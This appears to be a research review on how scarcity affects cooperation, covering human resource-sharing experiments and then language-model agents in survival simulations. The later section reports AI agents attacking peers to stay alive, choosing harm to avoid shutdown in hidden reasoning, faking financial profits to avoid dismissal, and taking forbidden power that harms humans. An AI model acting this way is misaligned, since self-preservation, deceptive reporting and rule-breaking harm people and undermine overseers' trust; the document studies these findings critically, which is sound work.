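In the Ethiopian forest game, imposed sanctions weakened participants' own motivation to cooperate when trees were abundant, but not when they were scarce. Elections raised cooperation in both conditions, and under scarcity they worked far better than imposed sanctions. Gatiso and colleagues attribute the success of elections to legitimacy. An institution of this kind can preserve a resource through a shortage even when no one's concern for others is strong enough to do so alone.

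### Regrowth and people who follow rules

The experiments so far inferred people's dispositions from how they used the resource. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *The social and ecological determinants of common pool resource sustainability*, instead measured a disposition before the game began. They gave people a rule that cost money to follow and recorded how willing each person was to obey it. The participants then shared a resource whose stock depended on how much the group had taken in the previous round.

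In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's theoretical model, even self-interested users preserve the resource indefinitely if it regrows fast enough. As a much simplified example, suppose four people will share the next catch equally. Someone who leaves a fish in the water gets a quarter of whatever it becomes, so they gain by leaving it if one fish turns into more than four by the next round. At lower growth rates, a selfish user does better to take the fish now, and the resource runs out.

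In the laboratory, groups preserved the resource only if it grew back quickly and enough members were willing to follow a rule that left them worse off. Slower regrowth could therefore end cooperation even in a group of committed rule-followers. Even when everyone would benefit from holding back, people may need some assurance that others will do so, because leaving a fish for the next round gains them nothing if a neighbour takes it first.

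The mix of people matters as well as their number. In an earlier paper, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov used the same kind of rule-following task to sort people into groups without telling them. Groups of rule-followers kept contributing to a shared fund, while groups of rule-breakers contributed less over time. In unsorted groups the two types behaved alike, so a study of only those groups would have missed the difference. The rule-followers seem to have been conditional cooperators, who share if others do, so they had less reason to share in mixed groups.

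This makes the advance measurement valuable, but it doesn't measure w, because a person may follow a costly rule out of respect for rules, without caring how the other players fare. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's results show that such people can preserve a shared resource under favourable conditions, but not that they would make sacrifices for their neighbours in a shortage.

### A psychological explanation for the mixed results

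*Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour* (Civai, Elbaek and Capraro, 2024) offers a framework for such conflicting findings. It defines scarcity as the feeling of not having enough of what one needs. In this framework, the feeling first draws attention to what is missing and takes up mental capacity, so people rely more on habits and rules of thumb. The effect on behaviour then depends on the person and the situation. Lasting factors, such as a capacity for empathy or the strength of a society's norms, strengthen or weaken this effect. Scarcity can also change temporary factors, such as guilt or expectations about others, which then influence behaviour.

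Whether people cooperate under scarcity depends a lot on whether helping others would bring back what they are missing. Civai and colleagues cite research showing that during the COVID-19 lockdowns, people who mainly missed social contact were more likely to cooperate in an economic game and to give up time outside to help shorten the lockdown. People who mainly missed their freedom were less likely to do either. Staying at home could help bring back the company the first group wanted, but it further restricted the second group's freedom.

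This idea explains some of the shared-pool experiments. Holding back can secure a future supply if others do the same, while taking more brings immediate relief. When the Colombian users could empty their pool, restraint no longer guaranteed that anything would be left, and they took more. The Spanish students could still save a small pool by harvesting less, and they did cut their harvest, though often not by enough to save the pool. The Ethiopian result also fits if the groups with few trees never came to expect restraint from each other.

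The framework explains the Thai fishers' behavior less well. It allows dependence on fishing to change how people respond to scarcity, but it doesn't explain why dependent communities would take more under moderate scarcity and not under severe scarcity. It also explains little about the $20 and $100 pools, since people with $20 to share were probably not short of anything they needed. The difference in stakes is a simpler explanation for those results.

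The larger problem is that a framework with so many influences can explain almost any result after the fact. To test it, researchers would need to measure people's expectations and predict the direction of the change before cutting the supply. None of the resource experiments measured attention or mental load, and changes in payoffs and expectations could explain most of their results even if scarcity had no effect on how people think.

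In *Scarcity and Cooperation*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) got around this problem by creating a feeling of scarcity while keeping the payoffs of the shared task the same. They had 60 students in China estimate the number of dots on a screen. Half had about one token throughout the dot task, and the other half had about ten. Everyone needed to keep at least one token to earn a small reward. The students with one token reported more stress and less confidence.

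Between these estimates, the students played a game in groups of four. Each could keep 8 yuan or put it all into a fund, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. A student who contributed lost 4 yuan and gave the other three a total of 12, so contributing required a w of at least 1/3. About 70% of the other players contributed in one part of the experiment, and about 30% in another.

| Other players who contributed | Students with about one token | Students with about ten tokens |
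|---|---|---|
| About 70% | 58% contributed | 39% contributed |
| About 30% | 23% contributed | 22% contributed |

Scarcity increased cooperation only when most of the others were cooperating. The two groups of students gave almost identical estimates of how often the others contributed, so different beliefs about the others are an unlikely explanation. A general rise in w is also unlikely, because the cost of contributing and the benefit to the others were the same in both parts of the experiment, so a higher w should have raised contributions in both. The result better fits a rule of cooperating when others do, which the students with few tokens followed more closely.

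This supports the part of the framework about social expectations, at least for mild scarcity in a laboratory. But the students were short of tokens, not of the money they were deciding whether to share, so keeping the money couldn't relieve their shortage. Users of a shrinking fishery or forest can relieve their shortage, at least for a while, by taking more.

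## What people carry over from earlier scarcity or plenty

In the Colombian experiment, people who had seen their shared pool shrink kept taking more than they had at first, even after it recovered. To study the lasting effects of such experiences, researchers offer the same choice to people who have lived through different conditions. Some researchers create those conditions in a laboratory in under an hour, while others compare communities that have had better or worse land and water for decades.

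### Habits formed in a laboratory

In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had people play many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma under one of two sets of rules, then gave everyone the same one-off choices. Under the first set, each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another with the same partner, so games lasted eight rounds on average. Under the second, the chance was 1/8, so most games ended after one round. Under both, mutual cooperation paid 4, mutual defection paid 1, and cooperating with a defector paid 0. Defecting on a cooperator paid 5 in the long games and 6 in the short ones.

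Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect, then defects for the rest of the game. In the long games, defecting gains you 1 point now and loses you 3 points in each later round, with seven later rounds on average. In the short games, it gains you 2 points now and loses you about 0.4 later. A selfish player does best to cooperate with this partner in the long games and defect in the short ones, and people learned to do roughly that. The 96 participants in the first experiment cooperated about 71% of the time in the long games and 15% in the short ones.

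After about 50 rounds, participants made several anonymous choices about passing money to people whose earlier play they didn't know. They got no feedback between choices, so this stage is a rough human equivalent of testing a frozen policy. Peysakhovich and Rand had given the short-game players a larger sum at the start, so both groups reached this stage with similar earnings. The table shows the average share of the money that participants passed on.

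| Choice | After long games | After short games |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to a shared fund | 39.5% | 26.2% |
| Gift to someone who can't respond | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Amount returned to someone who trusted them with money | 33.7% | 22.1% |
| Offer that the other person can reject | 38.3% | 35.0% |

The gift is the most informative choice. In this task, called the dictator game, one person receives 100 units and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The recipient can't retaliate or return the favour, so expectations about what the other person will do can't explain why one group gave more than twice as much. The groups differed least in the offers that the other person could reject. A rejection left both with nothing, so even a selfish person had a reason to offer a decent amount.

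When someone gives away one unit, they lose exactly what the recipient gains. Under the formula with a fixed weight on others (w), a person should therefore give nothing if their w is below 1 and everything if it is above 1. People who give a fifth fit neither case. They may value each additional unit less the more they have, or they may be following a norm about what a decent person gives.

Beliefs could still have affected giving, because people who had just met several cooperators might have assumed that the recipient was also kind and so deserved more. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the experiment online with 237 Americans, who gave to strangers who had not taken part in the earlier games. People gave 27.4% after playing with partners who returned cooperation and 16.5% after playing with partners who always defected.

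Most of the effect came from people who tend to go with their first answer. The researchers measured this tendency with three arithmetic puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. For example, two people's ages add up to 28 and one is 20 years older than the other, so how old is the younger? Many people say 8, but the answer is 4. Among the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, those who had played the long games passed on 16 percentage points more than those who had played the short ones. Among the 31 who got every puzzle right, the two groups did not detectably differ.

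Peysakhovich and Rand argue that the earlier games changed people's preferences through intuition. But if the long games had raised people's w, the careful thinkers should have acted on the higher value too. The pattern looks more like a habit, which people follow until they consider whether it suits the new situation. The evidence for this is indirect, because people who solve such puzzles may differ from others in many ways. Experiments that push people to decide quickly or intuitively have also had mixed results.

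### How far the habit spreads and how long it lasts

Cooperation has also carried over in experiments that encouraged it by other means. In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand had 516 people play ten rounds of a game in which groups of three contributed to a shared fund. In some groups, a computer occasionally inspected players and fined anyone who had held money back. Contributions averaged 83% in those groups and 46% in the others. In a dictator game afterwards, people from the inspected groups gave strangers 32.4% of their money, compared with 25.3% for people from the other groups.

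The fines were too small to make contributing profitable. Each point held back earned a player 0.5 or 0.6 points, while fines took away an average of only 0.3, even when inspections were most frequent. People may therefore have formed the habit because everyone around them was contributing.

Rand worked on both of these studies, but a separate team found the same kind of effect. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) had groups play two identical games with shared funds, but enforced cooperation in only one. Contributions generally rose in the other game too. In a 2017 working paper on the experiment, Engl and colleagues estimated this spillover at up to 30 to 40% of the direct effect of enforcement. Unlike Peysakhovich and Rand, they concluded that people's beliefs about others contributed to the spillover, along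 with their preferences.

The habit of giving seems to carry over more readily than the habit of punishing selfishness. In a second experiment with 122 people, Peysakhovich and Rand found that those who had played the long games spent more of their own money on punishing selfish strangers. But Stagnaro and colleagues found no direct effect of inspections on such punishment.

Nobody in these experiments went hungry or saw a resource shrink, and the researchers measured the effects within minutes. Peysakhovich and Rand also had no comparison group that skipped the first stage, so the long games may have made people more generous, or the short ones may have made them less so. To address how long such habits last, they cite two earlier experiments, by Duffy and Ochs (2009) and Fréchette and Yuksel (2013), in which people learned to cooperate when it was in their interest and then kept playing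 after it no longer was. Cooperation was higher at first but soon fell to a very low level. A cooperative habit can therefore outlast the conditions that rewarded it, but perhaps only until people have seen what they lose by cooperating.

The effects of experiencing competition may last longer. Peysakhovich and Rand cite a 2013 study by Herz and Taubinsky in which people who had traded in highly competitive markets cared much less about fairness in a later bargaining game, and this effect persisted.

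### Farmers who began with little water

Pfaff, Vélez and colleagues (2015) varied scarcity directly in *Framed field experiment on resource scarcity & extraction*. They recruited 320 people in a dry part of south-western Colombia, most of them agricultural workers, and put them in groups of five along an imaginary irrigation canal. The first person took as much water as they liked, the second chose from what was left, and so on to the fifth. Each unit was worth 100 pesos. Everyone also received five units of "rain" per round, which they couldn't share.

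Half the participants played four rounds with 20 units in the canal, then four with 60 and four with 100. The other half played the same rounds in the opposite order. Nobody knew in advance whether the water would rise or fall. The table uses Pfaff and colleagues' estimates to compare the shares people took of the water that reached them. The baseline is the share taken in the first four rounds by people who began with 100 units.

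| Water in the canal | When it came | First place | Second to fourth places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | At the start | Baseline | Baseline |
| 60 units | After 100 | +4 points | +5 points |
| 20 units | After 100 and 60 | +13 points | +11 points |
| 20 units | At the start | +8 points | +17 points |
| 60 units | After 20 | +12 points | +15 points |
| 100 units | After 20 and 60 | +14 points | +18 points |

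People who began with plenty of water took a larger share as it ran short. Those who began with little also took large shares, but didn't reduce them when water became plentiful. With 100 units in the canal, the person in first place took a share 14 points larger after early scarcity than without it, though the evidence is fairly weak. The evidence is stronger for the 18-point difference in the middle places.

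These comparisons are between one group's last four rounds and the other group's first four, so experience with the game could explain some of the gap. If experience alone made people greedier, they should also have taken a larger share of 20 units late in the game than early on. They didn't, but they were already taking most of that small amount, which left less room for an increase. The cleanest comparison is at 60 units, which both groups faced in rounds five to eight. People who had come from scarcity took about 8 points more in first place, which could easily be chance, and about 9 points more in the middle places, which is at the edge of statistical significance.

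One well-known theory predicts the opposite. If people judge what they get against what they are used to, someone who previously had 20 units should feel rich at 60 and be more willing to share, while someone who had 100 should feel deprived. Pfaff and colleagues suggest instead that people who had left little for their neighbours justified it to themselves by deciding that the neighbours mattered less. In this report's terms, scarcity would have lowered their w, and w would have stayed low when the water returned.

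The experiment can't confirm this explanation. People may have settled on a share in the early rounds and stuck to it. Fear of exploitation can't explain the result, because the person in first place had nothing to fear from the others. But a well-meaning person in first place might give up on leaving water for the people at the far end, believing that the second person would take most of it. The middle players did respond to the people upstream, taking about 2 points more of what reached them when those people took a share 10 points larger.

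### Herders on rich and poor pasture

A few rounds of shortage expose people to much less scarcity than a lifetime of it. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource scarcity, spite and cooperation*, compared 120 livestock herders from two areas of southern Namibia with almost the same population density. In an average season, pastures in one area produced 400 to 800 kg of plant matter per hectare, compared with less than 100 kg in the other. In the richer area, 63% of the herders rated their pasture as good or very good, compared with 17% in the poorer one.

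Each herder played two games, each once and anonymously, with others from the same place. The first was a public goods game, the standard test of whether people contribute to a shared fund. Three people each received 10 Namibian dollars and chose how much to put into the fund. Every dollar contributed paid 50 cents to each of the three. If everyone contributed everything, each ended up with 15 dollars. But a contributor lost 50 cents on each dollar contributed, while the other two gained a dollar between them, so contributing required a w of at least 1/2.

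The second was the joy-of-destruction game. Two people each received 10 dollars, and each could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of the other's, which gives these payoffs:

| | Partner leaves the money alone | Partner destroys |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave the money alone** | 10, 10 | 5, 9 |
| **Destroy** | 9, 5 | 4, 4 |

Destroying costs a player 1 dollar whatever the partner does, so a selfish player never does it. Under the formula, it makes sense only if w is below −1/5, meaning the player values the partner's loss of 5 dollars at more than 1 dollar. Economists call this preference spite.

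In the poorer area, 24 of 60 herders (40%) destroyed their partner's money, compared with 14 of 60 (23%) in the richer one. Prediger and colleagues describe this as twice as many, though the ratio is closer to 1.7. They had predicted more destruction in the poorer area, so they tested only for a difference in that direction and found a 4% probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 8%. The gap did remain when they accounted for herd size, age, education, friendships and conflicts within the group, and the players' beliefs.

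Contributions to the shared fund hardly differed. Herders gave an average of 4.73 dollars in the poorer area and 4.45 in the richer one.

### Spite or self-defence?

Prediger and colleagues also asked each herder what they expected their partner to do. The answers make the destruction easier to understand.

| Share who destroyed | Poorer pasture | Richer pasture |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who expected their partner to destroy | 93% | 69% |
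| Among those who did not | 22% | 7% |

These percentages imply that about 15 people in each area expected an attack, so the herders on poor pasture weren't noticeably more suspicious. They were more likely to destroy whether or not they expected an attack.

Someone who expects their partner to destroy 5 dollars of their money may destroy the partner's money without being spiteful in the sense above. If they do nothing, they end up with 5 dollars and their partner with 9, but if they destroy, both end up with 4. An inequity-averse person would give up a dollar to close the 4-dollar gap if each dollar of being behind bothered them at least as much as losing 25 cents. The researchers chose the game partly to rule out envy, since both players start with the same amount, but it rules out envy only for people who expect their partner to leave their money alone.

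The clearest evidence of spite therefore comes from herders who expected no attack but destroyed anyway. By the same calculation, there were about 10 in the poorer area and 3 in the richer one. The difference is suggestive, but this is a small number of people on which to base a conclusion about scarcity. The herders also stated their expectations after deciding, so some who destroyed out of spite may have claimed to expect an attack as an excuse.

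Of the 38 people who destroyed money, 37 also contributed to the shared fund. On average they gave 51% of their money, compared with 43% among those who hadn't destroyed any, though this difference could be chance. No fixed w can produce both choices, because destroying requires a w below −1/5 and contributing requires one of at least 1/2. A person who hates to fall behind and cooperates when others do could make both choices, which might explain the behavior of those who expected an attack. Prediger and colleagues suggest that people attend to different things in the two games. The shared fund offers everyone a gain, while in the other game a player can gain only a lead over the partner.

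A lifetime on poor pasture made no detectable difference to how much herders contributed in the public goods game, but playing a hostile game first lowered their contributions. Herders contributed 5.30 dollars when the public goods game came first and 3.86 dollars when it followed a few minutes of the joy-of-destruction game.

### Did the pasture cause the difference?

Researchers can't assign people to a lifetime of poor grazing, so the conclusion depends on whether the two groups were otherwise alike. All the herders were Nama, spoke the same language, were Christian and lived in the same political district. Most in both areas lived mainly off livestock.

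Cause and effect might still run the other way, if quarrelsome people had ruined their pastures or ended up on the worst ones. Prediger and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. The richer area's advantage comes from its geology, since its rocky ground lets water soak in. Newcomers need permission from traditional authorities and local water associations to settle, and nobody had moved into or out of the places studied in the previous ten years. The richer area also carries larger herds, so its pastures should have been the poorer ones if grazing determined how much grew.

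The first argument is the strongest. Ten years without migration is weak evidence about who settled where generations ago. Larger herds on better grass might even be a sign that people there manage their grazing well together. The main difficulty is that the study has only two areas, so any other difference between them could explain the result. For example, two-thirds of livestock owners in the richer area kept cattle, compared with about 12% in the poorer one. In both areas, herders who considered their own pasture poor were more likely to destroy. This would help to rule out such differences, but only six people in the richer area considered their pasture poor, and three of them destroyed.

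In the version published a year later, *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, Prediger and colleagues (2014) report that the result also holds when they allow for inequality within each group. Additional controls make some alternative explanations less likely, but the study still compares only two areas.

Scarcity on the pasture comes with competition, as it does in other common-pool resources, so the study can't show which of the two causes spite.

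### Villages that share a canal

Nie and Yang (2018), in *Resource Scarcity and Cooperation*, studied many villages within one irrigation district in Gansu, north-western China. In the 1960s, before the government built a reservoir and canals, each village reported how much irrigated land it had. Those that reported more received a larger water quota but had to supply more construction labour. Nie and Yang measured scarcity by dividing each village's arable land by its quota.

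Villagers with less water per field were more likely to coordinate their choice of crops and keep the local canals clean. They also contributed more in a public goods game unrelated to water.

Nie and Yang explain this with a model in which cooperation grows over time:

1. Each farmer divides their labour between their own fields and shared work such as clearing canals. When water is moderately scarce, an extra hour of shared work adds more to the harvest, so farmers do more of it.
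2. Farmers also care about a norm for how much shared work a person should do. They lose standing or feel bad if they fall short of it, and gain a little if they exceed it.
3. The norm in each period is the average amount of work that people did in the one before. As scarcity leads people to do more, the norm rises, and the higher norm leads them to do more still, until the two settle at a higher level.
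4. People apply the norm to unfamiliar situations, including an experimenter's game.

The last step is the same kind of carry-over that Peysakhovich and Rand produced in the laboratory, except that it comes from decades of canal work instead of 50 rounds of a game. The first step applies only while there is enough water for good management to make a difference, because farmers gain nothing by clearing a dry canal.

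The quotas may not be as accidental as they look. Villages that disliked shared labour could have reported less land and ended up short of water, but that would make the dry villages less cooperative, and Nie and Yang found them more cooperative. Over-reporting is more worrying, because villages that exaggerated their land would have received extra water. If their people were less honest then and still are, the villages with plenty of water would look less cooperative for reasons unrelated to water.

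Nie and Yang's result conflicts with the Namibian one less than they suggest. Both studies measured contributions to a public good, and the Namibian herders with poor pasture gave no less than the others. Scarcity in Namibia was associated with destruction, but the Chinese study measured only cooperation. The resources also differ. A canal needs joint work, which becomes more valuable to everyone as water gets scarcer, while poor pasture offers fewer ways for two herders to gain together.

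### One trait or several

Some of these results support a general tendency to help. Peysakhovich and Rand found that people who gave more to the shared fund also tended to give more in the dictator game, with a correlation of 0.5. But the Namibian herders who destroyed a neighbour's money were at least as generous as the rest. If all cooperative behaviour came from one trait, people who contributed to a fund should also be reluctant to destroy a neighbour's money.

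It is therefore safer to treat helping others when everyone can gain and refraining from harm when nobody can gain as separate tendencies. Long scarcity might weaken restraint while leaving helpfulness intact, or even strengthening it through shared work. A researcher in Namibia would have concluded either that scarcity made no difference or that it made people hostile, depending on whether they used only the public goods game or only the joy-of-destruction game.

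### Living with scarcity and falling into it

Neither the herders nor the villagers had gone from plenty to scarcity. They had grown up in the conditions they lived in, and their communities had had time to adapt. In both Namibian areas, people maintain water points together, watch each other's animals and help neighbours who are short of money. A community that has always had enough may have no such arrangements when a shortage comes, so we can't infer from the even contributions in Namibia how the richer area would behave if its grass failed.

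Sudden losses can have much harsher effects. Prediger and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Edward Miguel, who found that in rural Tanzania, murders of elderly women accused of witchcraft rose significantly after droughts and floods destroyed crops. The killers were usually relatives, and the victims came from poor households. These killings occurred in families near the edge of survival, where feeding one person may mean that another starves, and are not the normal response to a bad season.

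Pfaff and colleagues' canal study gives a milder but more direct comparison, because half the participants did move from more water to less. When the supply fell from 100 units to 60, those in the middle places still left more for others than people who had started in scarcity. When it fell to 20, the two groups took shares too similar to tell apart. Generosity from better times may have outlasted a moderate shortage but not a severe one. Even 100 units was not true abundance, though, because every unit someone took left one less for the people downstream. Those who shared at the start were already giving something up, and people who had shared only because they gave up nothing by it might have stopped sooner.

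The timing of a shortage could matter for communities that want to set up rules for a shared resource. The political economist Elinor Ostrom argued that users need to experience some scarcity first, because people don't organise to manage something that never runs out. Pfaff and colleagues' result suggests that waiting carries a risk, because people who have been through a severe shortage together may be less willing to leave anything for each other.

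## Language-model agents in survival simulations

Language models enter a simulation with habits formed elsewhere, just as the herders and farmers brought habits from their pastures and canals into the researchers' games. From the first step, some models share or hold back. Researchers have tested these habits by giving models a supply of energy, telling them they die or shut down when it runs out, and then making energy scarce. Some models attacked others or broke rules to stay alive and some didn't, but the wording of the instructions also seems to have made a large difference.

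### How a language model acts as an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so a program has to connect it to the simulated world. At each step, the program describes the agent's surroundings, energy and recent memories, along with the rules and the possible actions. The model replies with an action in a set format, and the program carries it out.

The model's network doesn't change during the simulation, so its policy is frozen in the sense used earlier. An agent can respond to past events only if the program includes them in the next description.

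The policy comes from two earlier stages of training. In pretraining, the model learned to predict text from a vast body of human writing, which includes accounts of generosity and of people killing each other over food. In assistant training, developers adjusted it to help users and avoid harm. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, compares the result to "genetic memory", since rewards in the simulated world did not shape the behaviour. A barren world is unfamiliar to such a model, but the model didn't learn to cooperate in a world of plenty the way a reinforcement-learning agent might.

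### From sharing food to having none

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents gather sugar. Their agents, whose instructions set no goal, lived on a 30-by-30 grid and could see a 5-by-5 area around them. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1 and reproducing used 150, while each piece of food supplied 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. An agent could also give energy to a nearby agent or attack it, killing it and taking its energy.

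Agents running on some models attacked even when food was available. Over 1,000 steps in which food grew back and the population could reach 60, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Those running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to attack more when they shared less. GPT-4.1 mini agents shared little and focused on reproducing.

Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. They repeated the trial with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the instructions. The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

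| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |

(The main text describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as peaceful only without the extra sentence, which contradicts the table.)

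One attacker sent its victim the message, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

An agent that stays still with 20 units lasts about 20 steps. If it immediately kills the other agent, it lasts about 40, so it gains 20 steps and its victim loses 20. That makes the trial a pure contest rather than a social dilemma, so GPT-4o's attacks are compatible with any weight on others (w) below 1, even a fairly generous one.

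Sharing only moves energy from one agent to the other. If Claude 3.5 Haiku valued every step of life equally, its gifts would require a w above 1, but it may have been following a norm of helping instead. The agents couldn't see that the whole grid was empty, and their instructions mentioned food. An attack would have increased the distance an agent could search from about 10 squares to 20.

### How much six trials can show

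Masumori and Ikegami don't report how many trials they ran, but their figures imply six for each model and version. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations also fit six trials. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.333 gifts per trial with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is what two gifts in one trial and none in the other five would give.

GPT-4o's 83.3% therefore means five attacks in six trials. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 36% to almost 100%. If the true rate were 36%, about one in forty sets of six trials would include five or more attacks. For Gemini's three attacks in six trials, the interval is about 12% to 88%. Even for a model that never attacked in six trials, the interval extends up to 46%.

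The effect of the game sentence on GPT-4o is also uncertain. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least as large as five attacks against one would still occur about 8% of the time. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the difference between GPT-4o and the Claude models. If the models did not differ, a gap at least as large as five attacks in six against none in six would occur about 1.5% of the time, and neither Claude model attacked in either version of the trial. More repetitions would narrow these ranges, but only for this scenario and wording.

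Masumori and Ikegami's data don't support their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although both are larger than some other models tested. The attack rate of over 80% that the abstract attributes to "the strongest models" comes from GPT-4o alone.

### A survival drive or a familiar story?

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because its other attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. An agent that wants to live has less reason to kill if it thinks its death is only part of a game.

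But a model might also attack because its training text contains many stories in which starving strangers turn on each other. Calling the situation a game changes the story as well as the apparent stakes, so the result fits either explanation. The instructions already encouraged a dramatic reading by telling agents that they would "die", offering the option to "attack and kill" and asking for their "thoughts and feelings". Milder words for attacking produced similar behaviour in preliminary tests, but those tests kept the threat of death. In a shared fishery, too, agents' readiness to sacrifice their peers depended on both scarcity and a single sentence of framing, according to *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

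Another of Masumori and Ikegami's experiments gives some evidence against a general survival drive. They told agents to collect treasure to the north and warned some of them that the route crossed poison and that they would "die soon" if they stepped on it. GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33.3%, which fits its attacks in the other trial. But Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time, although it had killed for energy in half of its trials, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, although it gave away its energy when food ran out. If a single drive explained both behaviors, models that killed to live should also have been reluctant to walk into poison.

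In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system could avoid shutdown by causing harm. They asked each model to write two sets of thoughts, one for users and one that would stay hidden, and to make a choice in each. OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5% and 2.9%.

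Lu and colleagues treat a model's hidden answers as the ones that guide its actions. But asking a model for secret thoughts encourages it to invent a two-faced character. Lu and colleagues also linked the harmful choices to a pattern of internal activity associated with self-preservation, and found that adjusting this pattern could change the choices. This is better evidence that the models represent self-preservation internally, though a model playing a character desperate to survive might use the same pattern.

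Masumori and Ikegami acknowledged that the behaviour might be either "genuine goal formation or sophisticated pattern matching". In a later project, *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) suggest that language models may already have a latent disposition towards self-maintenance. Yet they didn't rely on it to appear under the usual instructions. When they built agents to keep themselves running on a budget, they removed or reversed default instructions that presented the agent as an assistant and discouraged self-preservation.

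Whether an agent has a survival drive or is following a story matters for predicting when it will attack. A survival drive should produce attacks wherever killing prolongs the agent's life. An agent following a story might attack even if killing brought no energy, and stay peaceful in an equally deadly situation that resembled a different kind of story. Researchers could test this by changing the benefit of an attack while keeping the rest of the description the same.

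### Other worlds and newer models

Some models that were peaceful in the two-agent trial, or closely related models, have attacked in other simulations. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini in another version of Sugarscape. They told the agents that genetic differences made aggression more likely, but these differences explained less than 0.1% of the variation in decisions to attack. The agents attacked more when they had more sugar than their neighbour, which made them more likely to win, although they couldn't see how much the neighbour had.

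Moroni and colleagues also criticise the earlier study for reporting attack rates without separating the ability to attack from the decision to attack. An agent that never meets a neighbour can't attack one, so they compared the number of attacks with the number of opportunities. The distinction matters less in the two-agent trial, where the agents began side by side, than in the larger populations.

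Pasichnyk put 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a small world and varied how much food each needed per turn. When each agent needed 2 units, the agents made 76 and 85 attacks in two runs of 60 turns. When each needed 7, they made 19 attacks, but nearly all the agents had died by turn 20. Attacks made up roughly 12% of actions in the first setting and 9% in the second, so the total fell mostly because the agents died sooner.

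The easier setting wasn't truly abundant either. Eight food sites each produced 3 units per turn, enough for 12 agents each needing 2. Successful trades peaked at 29 when the need was 5, compared with 11 or 12 when it was 2 and 8 when it was 7. Pasichnyk argues that moderate pressure encourages cooperation, but most settings had only one run. The attacks do show that a Claude model can be aggressive when its instructions contain no advice on how to behave.

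Nobody seems to have repeated the two-agent trial with models from 2026. The closest test is *Emergence World*, by Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), which ran five simulated towns for 15 days. Each town had ten agents that needed to earn energy to stay alive, and the rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The crime figures count successful thefts, punches and acts of arson. They come from an account, also titled *Emergence World*, by Emergence AI, the company behind the study.

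| Models running the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |

The GPT-5-mini agents all died within seven days because they didn't take the actions needed to survive, which is hard to reconcile with a strong survival drive. In the Gemini town, crime continued although every agent survived. Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in their own, so their restraint may have depended on how others behaved.

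Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and found similar overall outcomes, but these figures come from one run per town. They gave every town the same starting resources, so the results show how models differ under pressure, not how any model responds to a fall in supply. Limited energy also doesn't always lead to aggression. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) found that small models that lost energy for every piece of text they generated rarely chose sabotage, even when told to maximise their own energy.

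### When survival conflicts with human welfare

A model may behave well while it is safe because it gives up nothing by doing so. Lu and colleagues had four models report a company's finances for five years and warned them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. All four reported accurately in the two profitable years. By the third year of losses, three of them faked a profit in four of five runs, and the fourth did so in two of five.

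In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested four copies of the same model that had to last 13 turns, using one unit of power per turn. The agents could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, give power to each other or take 10 units from a city grid. The instructions said that taking from the grid was forbidden because it "directly harms humans" by cutting power to hospitals and homes. The researchers compared scarcity with two levels of supply at which the agents could survive without taking from the grid.

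Each agent needed about 12.5 units to survive. Under scarcity, each began with 10 and the shared battery held 10, so all four could live if each drew 2.5. In the other two conditions, each agent and the battery began with 15 units in one and 30 in the other. Mohammadi and Yavari ran each of 11 models ten times in each condition. The table shows the average number of times the four agents took power from the grid per run, and the percentage of agents that survived under scarcity.

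| Model | Start with 30 | Start with 15 | Start with 10 | Survived, start with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40% |
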